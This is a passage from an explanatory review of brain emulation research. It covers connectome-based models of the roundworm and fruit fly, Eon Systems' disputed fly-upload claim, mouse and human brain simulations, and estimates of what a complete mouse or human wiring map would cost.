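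Other models cover more of the wiring or more behaviours. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, a University of Washington thesis, combines the complete connectome with a body. Stimulating the right neurons makes the model crawl forwards and backwards, and suitably timed stimuli produce turning and avoidance. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) focuses on the premotor neurons, which help control the direction of crawling. Given realistic input signals, it reproduces the seemingly random switching between forward and backward movement. *The roles of feedback loops in the Caenorhabditis elegans rhythmic forward locomotion* (2025) uses an evolutionary algorithm to tune the neurons' electrical properties until the simulated worm moves like a real one.

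Some models predict activity well without trying to reproduce its causes. In 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best could predict subsequent activity for up to about 20 seconds. They estimated that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (May 2026) presents a model that predicts a worm's movements from neural recordings kept out of its training data, and can also predict neural activity from the worm's body shape. Because each experiment records only some of the neurons, the modellers simplified by treating each neuron's activity as dependent on the worm's behaviour and otherwise independent of the other neurons. The resulting simulation is useful, but it can't show how one neuron affects another.

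Realistic movement is an especially weak test of emulation. *A leap in behavioral modelling*, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, describes a 2024 model by Costa and colleagues that closely matches the speed of real worms and how often they change behaviour. The model works from statistics of body shapes and has no neurons. A stricter test is to stimulate or remove the same neuron in the model and in a real worm, then compare the responses. OpenWorm now plans something close to this. Its *Master Reference List* names the recordings by Randi and colleagues as primary data for validating its model.

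### Is the wiring insufficient, or the measurement?

Forty years with the simplest map available have not produced a working copy of the worm, so one could conclude that a connectome is the wrong starting point and that larger maps may not help either. The Princeton experiment supports part of this view, because it showed that some signals in the worm don't travel along the wiring, so no choice of synaptic strengths can account for them.

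That counts against emulating a worm from its wiring alone, which the 2008 roadmap never proposed. It doesn't show that a model would fail if it also included the signs and strengths of the synapses and the chemical signals, and nobody has had the data to build such a model.

People who work on worm simulation tend to blame this shortage of data. The *Asterisk* essay points out that when OpenWorm and Nemaload began, measuring a neuron's electrical properties accurately meant attaching an electrode to it, which is feasible for about three neurons at once. Much better calcium indicators arrived between 2013 and 2015. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Körding, 2025) adds that the existing datasets are too small, and that the wiring, molecular and activity data came from different worms. It proposes stimulating and recording all the neurons in living worms, then mapping the wiring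 and molecules of the same animals. These researchers would benefit from more funding for such work, but their account of the missing data is hard to dispute.

There is also some direct evidence that better measurement helps. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a fairly simple model that allows connections only where the map has synapses, but sets their strengths from recordings of worms under optogenetic stimulation. In August 2025 The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reported on two preprints that found the wiring can predict neural activity, even though it looks little like a map of functional connections. Randi and colleagues got a poor fit when they adjusted the strengths themselves, but they used a simplified fitting method, so their result is compatible with these findings. The findings suggest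 that the wiring is informative once somebody has measured how the connections behave.

The second reading therefore seems closer to the truth, though the missing measurements go well beyond the wiring. Money would help, but the work is slow even in a worm. Neuroscience News' *Decoding Brain Signals* reports that the Princeton atlas, which covers only the head, took seven years and nearly 10,000 stimulations, one neuron at a time. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. If a model built from such data still failed to predict how worms respond to new disturbances, the case against emulation would be much stronger.

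Even this reading is discouraging for larger brains, because researchers can shine light through a whole worm and pool results from many animals with nearly the same neurons, and they can do neither with people. But the worm may be an unusually bad case for wiring maps. Most of its neurons don't spike, and chemicals can drift across its tiny body faster than they could cross a large brain. Models of the fruit fly, built mainly from its wiring and predictions of whether each connection excites or inhibits, have had more success.

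## The fruit fly: a wiring map that produces some behaviour

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has about 500 times as many neurons as the roundworm. It flies, courts, finds its way around and forms long-term memories. In October 2024 a large collaboration called FlyWire published the first wiring map of a whole adult fly brain, and on the same day other researchers published a model built from the map. The model predicts fairly well which neurons make a real fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with, but it can't reproduce everything a fly does.

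### From tissue to wiring map

Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, started from electron-microscope images that another team had taken of thin slices of one female fly's brain. They realigned the images, and software traced the neurons from each slice to the next. People then had to correct the software's mistakes. At first, fly laboratories corrected the neurons they were studying. Later, teams at Princeton and Cambridge did most of the rest, with help from volunteers. The proofreading took about 33 person-years. When proofreaders checked 826 neurons again, they found little left to correct.

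The finished map has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. One program located the synapses, and another predicted which transmitter each neuron releases. The transmitter is a good clue to whether a neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

The wiring diagram is missing more than half of the roughly 130 million synapses that the software detected. The software could assign 94% of the sending sides to a proofread neuron but only 45% of the receiving sides, because most receiving sides sit on thin twigs that nobody had reattached. Strong connections consist of many synapses, so most of them should still appear in the diagram. In their own analyses, Dorkenwald and colleagues ignored any connection with fewer than five synapses because it might be a detection error. The images were also too coarse to show electrical synapses.

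A map of one fly's brain would be of limited use if every fly were wired differently. When FlyWire researchers compared their map with an earlier one of part of another fly's brain, the strong connections and the number of neurons of each type largely agreed. The main neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells, varied much more. This variation matters much more for emulating a particular fly than for modelling a typical one.

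### A model with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built their model from an earlier FlyWire snapshot of 127,400 neurons. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, most of the neurons it lacked were light receptors. Every neuron in the model is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and all of them have the same settings. Two equations govern each one:

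dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the push it is getting from its synapses, also in mV. The voltage drifts towards v₀ + g, while the push itself fades within a few milliseconds. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, drops back to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. Its spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach the neurons it connects to, and then changes the g of each by

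w = ±0.275 mV × the number of synapses in the connection.

The sign is negative if the sending neuron's predicted transmitter is GABA or glutamate, and positive otherwise.

When a connection has 100 excitatory synapses, one spike adds 27.5 mV to the receiving neuron's g, but g decays faster than the voltage can follow, so the voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV. Firing requires a rise of 7 mV. The neuron will fire if a second such spike arrives within about 15 milliseconds, and otherwise its voltage returns to rest.

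Neurons in the model fire only after the experimenter activates some of them. Shiu and colleagues began with the neurons that detect sugar at the tip of the proboscis. Signals from these neurons pass through second-order neurons such as G2N-1, then through premotor neurons such as Roundup, to the motor neuron MN9. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, a movement that is easy to see in a living fly. When the sugar neurons fire 10 times a second, 45 neurons in the model respond, and this rises to 455 when they fire 200 times a second.

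Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, the 0.275 mV, and took the rest from the map and from earlier work on flies. They chose 0.275 mV so that sugar neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9 to roughly 80% of its maximum, which means MN9's response to sugar is partly built in. But the response also depends on the wiring, because when they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 versions.

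To find out which neurons carry the signal, the researchers activated each of the 200 that responded most strongly, one at a time. They also silenced each in turn while the sugar neurons fired. In the model, 47 neurons responded to sugar and could each activate MN9 alone. Silencing any one of 14 of these cut MN9's firing by at least a fifth.

### How the predictions fared in living flies

Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger proboscis extension. In the model, all ten also responded to sugar, and eight activated MN9. Five of the ten are necessary for the normal response to sugar, and the model correctly identified three of those five.

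The model got some neurons wrong. One called Phantom triggers proboscis extension in real flies, yet it appears to be inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues suspect that it silences another inhibitory neuron, Scapula, which normally inhibits Roundup. The model can't reproduce this because its Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. They also suspected that Usnea, another neuron the model got wrong, works through neuropeptides. When they blocked an enzyme needed to make neuropeptides, only in Usnea, the effect was the same as silencing the neuron. As in the worm, some important signals don't appear in the wiring map.

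They then ran a broader test, using light to activate each of 106 types of neuron from the feeding region in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and activating 10 of those made the flies lift the proboscis. It predicted that the other 95 would not activate MN9, but activating 4 of those also made the flies lift the proboscis.

Some of the model's predictions were about effects not yet known. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though less strongly than bitter taste does. In living flies, activating them reduced the response to low concentrations of sugar but did not stop the response to high concentrations, whereas activating the bitter-sensing neurons stopped both.

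The best test of the model may be one from grooming, because synapse counts alone give the wrong prediction. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that helps trigger antennal grooming. JO-CE makes 103 synapses onto aBN1 and JO-F makes 78, which suggests that both should activate it. In the model, only JO-CE does so robustly, apparently because JO-F also excites neurons that inhibit aBN1. Recordings from living flies showed the same difference.

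The model's results depend heavily on its assumption that glutamate always inhibits neurons, when in flies it can also excite them. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory instead, bitter taste no longer suppressed MN9, and the false-alarm rate in the 106-type test rose from 1% to 16%. Changing the 0.275 mV value by 30% in either direction worsened the results much less.

### Where the 91% and 95% come from

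News reports and company announcements have given two accuracy figures for this model. One of them, 91%, is in the paper. Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experimental results, and 91% agreed. Most of those predictions came from the test of 106 cell types, where the correct answer was nearly always "no". Without that test, accuracy was 84%.

Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the start-up Eon Systems, wrote in *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, but the paper doesn't report 95% as an overall score. Futurism repeated the figure as the model's accuracy in predicting the behaviour of "the simulated fly", although the 2024 model had no simulated body. The figure most likely comes from the 106 cell types, because the model was right about 101 of them. Removing those 106 predictions from the full set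 leaves about 49 right out of 58, which matches the paper's 84%.

Answering "no" for all 106 types would have scored 87%. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 types that lift the proboscis, with one false alarm. These percentages do not measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model can reproduce.

The contrast with the worm is also smaller than it looks. The Princeton team that stimulated worm neurons measured how strongly each neuron in the head affected every other. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether one motor neuron would fire at all. They chose feeding partly because the whole path from taste to muscle control lies inside the mapped brain. They also don't trust the model's exact firing rates. Even so, getting this much from synapse counts and predicted transmitters is a success, and nobody has done the equivalent in the worm.

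### Training a wiring map to see motion

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same values for the unknown properties. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) had a computer search for these values instead. Their model covers 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the visual system that detects motion. They assembled its wiring from older, partial maps and repeated the same local pattern across 721 columns, which is roughly how the fly's eye is built.

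The wiring fixes which neurons connect and the relative strength of connections between the same two cell types. The 734 remaining unknowns are a resting voltage and a time constant for each cell type, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. The time constant sets how quickly a neuron responds. Without the map there would have been more than a million unknowns.

Lappalainen and colleagues found the 734 values by training the model to estimate the direction and speed of movement in video clips. They used gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which computes how each value affects the error and adjusts the values to reduce it. A small extra network turned the model neurons' activity into an estimate. It received only the activity at that instant, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings from real neurons.

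They trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with results from 26 experimental studies. Researchers already knew whether 32 cell types respond more to light getting brighter or dimmer, and the typical prediction across the ten models was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that the T4 and T5 neurons detect motion, which had taken neuroscientists years of experiments to establish. With the real wiring but random values for the unknowns, the model still predicted the preference for brighter or dimmer light correctly, but predicted the response to motion direction poorly. Training with only a rough map of which cell types connect gave poor predictions.

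Models that performed well on the task could still get individual neurons wrong. In some of the 50 models, a neuron called T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in flies. In others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The three groups had average errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so task error barely distinguished the correct preference from its opposite. One measurement of the real T4c was enough to identify the correct group, and the models in that group were also right about two of the neurons that feed into T4c. A few well-chosen recordings could therefore replace many, at least where the wiring has narrowed the possibilities this much.

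To use this method, researchers have to know what a circuit is for. That is easy enough for motion vision, but it's much less clear what task to set for the circuits behind courtship or sleep, let alone for a whole brain.

### Eon's fly and the claim of an upload

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. Eon's chief executive called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). Uploading normally means emulating a particular individual's brain.

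Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained what was in the video. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, and colleagues had joined his 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body with 87 joints that other researchers had built. The two take turns in a loop:

1. Something in the virtual world, such as sugar on a leg or dust on an antenna, activates the matching sensory neurons.
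2. The brain model calculates its response.
3. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into commands such as "go forward" or "turn".
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

Fifteen milliseconds is long enough for a signal to cross several synapses in the brain model, and Eon Systems acknowledge that it may be too slow for some behaviours.

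Nearly everything that looks lifelike in the video happens in step 4. The fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord that controls the body, but Eon's software reads only a handful. DNa01 and DNa02 steer, oDN1 sets the forward speed, another triggers grooming, and MN9 triggers eating. Eon compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals. Controllers, rather than the brain model, move the legs. They had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, and the team set by hand how strongly each neuron's activity affects them.

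The video also shows bursts of activity in the visual system, taken from the model by Lappalainen and colleagues. Eon Systems call this activity somewhat "decorative", because it hardly affects what the fly does. The fly finds its food using taste cues. Its synapses never change, so it can't learn, and its hunger never changes either. The post warns against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can recover a fly's whole range of behaviour.

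These limits are fair and clear, but they are hard to reconcile with the announcement. Andregg also admitted that the fly cannot form long-term memories and that nobody had scanned its body, so the team could not trace its real motor neurons. Yet he claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for it. That figure is the model's 2024 score for predictions about neurons, from before it had a body. Neither the announcement nor the technical post compares the virtual fly's behaviour with a real fly's. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, had privately urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

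The most damaging criticism, from the essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, is that the video would look much the same if the brain model were replaced with a short script that grooms when there is dust, eats when there is sugar and otherwise walks. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, likewise warned that a body that can already walk can make almost any signal look like behaviour. An example appeared within two weeks of the announcement. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that researchers got a network based on the roundworm's connectome to control a virtual fly's body. They used deep learning, whereas Eon set its connections by hand, but the result still shows that a fly-like walk doesn't require a fly's brain.

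Andregg's defence, which the essay quotes from an interview with The Verge, is that uploading comes in degrees. On that view, the 2024 model was already a partial upload, as is any model with some real wiring, so the word no longer means much. Eon's system is useful for testing ways to connect a brain model to a body, but the evidence that its brain model resembles a fly's brain still dates from 2024. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that, at the time, Eon had published code for the brain model but not for its link to the body, which was the new part.

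### Joining the brain to the nerve cord

Eon had to use ready-made controllers partly because the FlyWire map stops at the neck and so leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The cord contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings. Two maps published in 2026 include the cord.

The first appeared in June, in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026). It covers the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, with about 160,000 neurons. Software traced the neurons, and 155 people spent a total of 38.6 person-years correcting its work. The researchers also worked out which muscles, sense organs and internal organs many of the neurons serve. Rachel Wilson, one of the researchers, told The Transmitter that earlier maps were like "a brain in a vat" (*Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior*).

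Bates and colleagues used a simplified simulation of how signals spread through the wiring to estimate how much each neuron influences others. The strongest influences on a motor neuron usually came from sensory neurons in the same part of the body, forming local loops. Longer connections between the brain and cord link these loops, and the brain regions for learning and navigation seem to supervise them rather than drive each movement. If this is right, much of the control of a fly's movement happens in circuits that Eon's model leaves out.

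It is still a prediction from anatomy, and the map has large gaps. Only 18% of the synapses that software detected have an identified neuron on both sides. Martha Bhattacharya, a neuroscientist who did not take part, told The Transmitter that experiments must now test the loops, because wiring has failed to match function before in flies and worms.

The male map, which also covers both brain and cord, followed in *Cell* in September, in Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* reports 125 million synaptic connections. Greg Jefferis, one of the project's leaders, told HHMI Janelia, the institute that ran it, that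 researchers can now get "from eyes to legs in one go". *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (2026), by Januszewski and Jain, describes one such path, from light receptors through a type of visual neuron found only in males to a neuron involved in movement.

A simulation could now, in principle, send its signals through the fly's own motor circuits. Researchers would still have to measure what the map leaves out, including how the muscles respond.

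### Flies that play video games

Within days of the male map's release, people were posting videos of the connectome playing games. In one, a virtual fly played Beat Saber, in which players slice blocks in time to music. In others, a fly brain played the shooting game Doom, acted in Minecraft or controlled a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the projects' source code and found that most of those he could check did not show a full loop from sensation to movement.

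The Beat Saber player's creator said it had trained so heavily on one track that it could not play others. It also made little use of its visual input. Some other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, which could learn the game regardless of what the connectome did. Others used the game score to adjust the connectome's own connections. Mineault thinks the results are fun but that the fly's wiring is irrelevant to them. He writes that getting a full loop to work with the wiring intact is still a research problem.

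Training is not a flaw in itself. Lappalainen and colleagues also trained their model, but they checked it against recordings from real neurons and showed that it did worse with less of the real wiring. The game projects could shuffle the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did for a control in 2024, then train again and see whether the fly plays worse.

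## Mouse and human brains: large simulations and missing measurements

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fruit fly's, and a human brain has about 86 billion. Nobody has mapped the full wiring of either, so for twenty years most modellers who simulate them have used statistics to fill in the missing measurements. They measure a sample of neurons and connections, then generate the rest to match the sample's averages.

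### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to reconstruct the mouse brain on a supercomputer. In 2009 he said a detailed, working artificial human brain was possible within ten years. He also launched the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with European Union funding and a total budget of about €1 billion.

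Blue Brain's best-known result is a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex, the brain's outer layer, from a two-week-old rat. Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015) describe it in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*. They recorded from and stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain, and reconstructed the shapes of 1,009. The model needed 31,000 neurons, so the team copied the reconstructed shapes with small random variations and placed the copies in the cortex's six layers at realistic densities. They also gave each copy one of a set of electrical models fitted to recordings.

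The researchers had no wiring map, so they used rules to decide which neurons connect. A synapse was possible wherever the branches of two simulated neurons came close enough. The program then kept only enough of these to match the numbers found in real tissue. This produced about 8 million connections, made up of 37 million synapses.

The model's wiring is an informed guess at a typical piece of rat cortex rather than a copy of any one rat's, so the model is a simulation and not an emulation. It did fairly well as a simulation. Without further tuning, it reproduced the results of a range of experiments on brain slices and living animals that the team had not used to build it. It also switched sharply between a state in which the neurons fire together and one in which they fire independently. Markram and colleagues concluded that researchers can produce a dense map of a circuit without measuring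 everything in it. That seems right for the circuit's average properties, but what an individual animal has learned presumably depends on which particular synapses are strong, and that can't be worked out from averages.

Many neuroscientists objected to the Human Brain Project before this model appeared. In July 2014 more than 150 of them signed an open letter to the European Commission, and hundreds more added their names later. They thought the project was too narrow and badly run, and they threatened to boycott it. Many also believed that far too little was known about the brain to justify trying to simulate all of it. A mediation panel largely sided with the critics in 2015. The project changed its leadership and put more effort into shared data and computing services for neuroscience. Those services, now called EBRAINS, were its main legacy when it ended in 2023.

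Blue Brain closed in December 2024. It left open-source simulation software, an atlas of the cells in 737 regions of the mouse brain, and a cortex model about 140 times the size of its 2015 one. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* describes this model, which includes connections between neighbouring regions. A reviewer whose comments were published with the paper called the work relatively incremental because most of the simulations still used only one or a few small columns of tissue. The reviewer also objected that none of them represented an animal doing a task or feeling a relevant touch. Nearly twenty years after Blue Brain began, neither project had produced a simulated mouse or human brain that behaves like a real one.

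### One cubic millimetre, measured

The MICrONS project instead tried to measure one small piece of one mouse's brain as completely as possible. The National Institutes of Health and IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the project, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*.

The researchers first recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex while the mouse watched videos. They then sliced the same cubic millimetre of tissue and imaged it with electron microscopes. The resulting dataset, published in April 2025, covers more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. For many neurons, researchers could see both what makes the cell respond and which cells it connects to, a combination that the fly and worm maps lack.

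The combination showed that neurons that respond to similar features in a video are more likely to share a synapse than neurons that respond to different ones. This holds even when the branches of both pairs come equally close, so closeness doesn't explain it. That is a problem for models like Blue Brain's, which use closeness and average counts to determine which neurons connect. Modellers can add the new rule to their programs, but it came from measuring the tissue, and there may be more such rules that nobody has found.

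The dataset is still far from an emulation of even this cubic millimetre. Software traced most of the wiring, and people were still correcting the tracing when Schons described the project in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Many fibres that enter the tissue come from cells outside it, so their activity is missing. A cubic millimetre is between a few hundredths and a few tenths of a percent of a mouse brain, depending on how one counts, and roughly a millionth of a human one.

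### Larger simulations with the same gaps

Brain simulations have grown much faster than the data they are based on. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists several early simulations, including an IBM model of cat visual cortex with 1.6 billion neurons and nearly 900 billion synapses. In 2012 IBM and a US national laboratory ran a network of 530 billion simple neurons, six times as many as a human brain has, about 1,500 times slower than real time. Despite its size, this network did not bring anyone close to emulating a human brain.

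In November 2025, American and Japanese researchers simulated a whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, which supplied the biological data, told GeekWire that each simulated neuron consists of hundreds of compartments. Simulating one second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds, which is fast for a model this detailed.

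The neurons are less lifelike than the number of compartments suggests. Neulite's *Publication*, a page by the developers of the simulation software, calls them "perisomatic" models. These have active ion channels only around the cell body, so their branches can't do calculations of their own. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain*, the data came from the institute's databases of cell types and of connections in the mouse brain. The connection database shows how strongly regions project to one another, so the modellers had to fill in the connections between individual neurons.

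Arkhipov also acknowledged that the synapses don't learn, the sensory input is crude, and the model leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how large groups of neurons respond. He thought Fugaku could hold a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, but stressed that running a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

Human-scale models use much simpler neurons and less data. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. Schons reports that they simulated about five minutes of activity at 1/120 of real speed, which works out to about ten hours of computing. They based the wiring on an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, between a tenth and a fifth of the real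 number. The model reproduced some features of a resting brain's activity and responded to visual input.

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated up to 100 trillion synapses on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. They divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks and used one kind of MRI scan to measure the volume of grey matter in each, which set the number of neurons there. Another kind of MRI scan gave a rough estimate of how strongly each pair of blocks connects. An average block of cortex in the model holds about 870,000 neurons, and neither scan shows which of them connect. The program assigned connections at random, in line with the estimates, and drew their strengths and delays from bell curves.

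This wiring contains so little information that the software can save memory by regenerating a neuron's synapses from a random-number seed each time the neuron fires, instead of storing them. In a test on less than 1% of the brain's regions, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use by almost four-fifths. The method works only because the synapses are random and never change. Nobody could regenerate a measured connectome from a seed, so an emulation would have to store every synapse and update those that change with learning.

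The table shows where the main parts of each model came from.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Taken from measurements | Filled in by rules or at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat cortex, 2015 | 31,000 | 37 million | Shapes of 1,009 neurons, electrical recordings, cell densities | Other neurons' shapes, all individual connections |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Shapes and electrical behaviour of sampled cells, links between regions | All individual connections |
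| Fudan human brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | MRI scan of one person | All individual connections |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Grey matter volumes and links between blocks, from MRI | All individual connections, with their strengths and delays |

Models with statistical wiring can match real recordings. *Bio-realistic multiscale modeling of cortical circuits* describes an Allen Institute model of mouse visual cortex with 230,000 neurons. The model uses measured connection probabilities and reproduces typical firing rates and how selectively neurons respond to the direction of movement. There is much less evidence for CerebroSim. Feng and colleagues compare a "normal" and an "epileptic" version of the model by describing the firing patterns of 5,638 neurons, and they acknowledge an apparent mismatch between such simulations and real brain scans.

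### What a mouse map would cost

Replacing the random connections with real ones would require a wiring map. Schons recounts a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years. Running twenty electron microscopes for about five years would cost $200–300 million. Correcting the software's tracing errors by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, more than 95% of the total.

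Mouse neurons are expensive to proofread because they are long and heavily branched. Schons gives 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. At that rate, the mouse's 70 million neurons would need 2.8 billion hours, or 1.4 million person-years, compared with about 33 person-years for the FlyWire map. Schons also puts the cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000, which gives

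70 million neurons × $1,000 = $70 billion.

That is three to ten times the Wellcome figure, which works out to $100–300 per neuron. Schons doesn't reconcile the two, but the Wellcome estimate presumably assumed faster or cheaper checking than laboratories can do now.

Automated proofreading could change these sums more than any other advance. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of human-checked reconstructions to recognise the shapes of real neurons. It scores how plausible a neuron's shape would be if two traced fragments were joined. Schons reports that this cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. The $70 billion would then fall to $875 million, and Wellcome's range to roughly $90–260 million. Adding imaging brings the total to between $0.3 billion and $1.2 billion. This assumes that the 80-fold saving holds across a whole brain, including for fibres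 that run from one end to the other, where one wrong join can connect the wrong regions.

Two other methods might reduce the cost further. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells it up to twentyfold, so that ordinary light microscopes can show the synapses. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins and makes them visible with coloured antibodies, so that software can match fragments of the same cell. Schons thinks a mouse map could take about five years and $100 million with these methods and PATHFINDER. Expansion also lets researchers label receptors and other molecules that electron microscopes miss, which may matter more for emulation than the savings.

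A human map is much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues report a cost of about $100 per neuron, but only for small animals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of their findings, shows the cost falling towards $1 by 2030. It sets a budget of $1 billion for a mouse map, or about $14 per neuron, and $100 billion for a human map, or about $1.16 per neuron. Schons also considers a human map for $1 billion, which would allow about one cent per neuron.

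If proofreading a rodent neuron costs $1,000, an 80-fold saving cuts that to $12.50, which is just within the mouse budget, excluding imaging. At that price per neuron, proofreading a human brain would cost more than $1 trillion. Applying the same saving to the Wellcome figures gives $110–320 billion, which is still over budget. The mouse target therefore looks realistic with existing tools, but the human target depends on at least one more large improvement.

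Even a complete map would leave activity unmeasured. The largest optical recordings take about 20 million readings a second. Schons calculates that following every neuron would take 14 billion readings a second in a mouse, 700 times as many, and 17.2 trillion in a human, 860,000 times as many. His optimistic forecast is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows that costs could be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. His cost estimate for the human emulation already assumes that mapping gets cheaper, since he puts a first human map at roughly $100 billion at current equipment prices.

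### Models that learn from recordings

Another approach is to train a model to predict recorded activity without modeling the wiring. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, describes such a model of mouse visual cortex that came out of the MICrONS work. Trained on 900 minutes of recordings, it can predict how tens of thousands of neurons will respond to new images and videos. Neuroscience News' *Digital Mouse Brain Twin Offers New Window Into Neural Function* reports that it can also predict the type and location of neurons, so activity evidently carries some information about anatomy.

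Researchers can use such a model to try out thousands of images and then show the most interesting ones to a real mouse. But accurate predictions don't make the model an emulation. Training gives the network whatever internal connections help it predict, and these need not resemble the mouse's. Two networks could predict the same responses equally well but make different predictions about the effect of silencing one type of neuron, much as the fly vision models differed on T4c. A recording also shows only what the brain did under the experiment's conditions, and a mouse doesn't use most of what it knows while watching videos.

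In humans the recordings are much coarser. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* reports on brain models of 6,986 people. Each model represents 90 brain regions instead of individual neurons, and the researchers adjusted it until it matched that person's MRI signals. In a test on about 2,000 of the participants, personalised models fitted the signals 12% better than group models. These models may be useful for studying dementia, but 90 regions are too little detail to contain a person's memories.

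Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) lays out a more ambitious plan, with ten rounds of experiments that each cover a further area of mental life. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. The team scans them with a powerful MRI machine that locates activity to about a millimetre, then with wearable magnetic sensors that time it to about a millisecond. An AI model learns to predict both kinds of signal and the volunteers' behaviour. Private donors fund the project, which was still at an early stage as of November 2026.

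The team's boldest idea, which it calls the super-resolution hypothesis, is that a model forced to match the location and timing of brain activity and the behaviour all at once will describe brain activity in finer detail than any of the recordings, perhaps as well as electrodes inside the brain could. This could work to the extent that brain activity follows regular patterns, which the model could learn and use to fill in the rest. But a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, and many different firing patterns would produce the same scanner signal. The project plans to test its model on new conditions and other groups' data, and to compare it with simpler baselines. Those tests can show that the model predicts scans well, but checking the fine detail would require comparing it with recordings from inside human brains, which surgeons sometimes make in patients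 with epilepsy.

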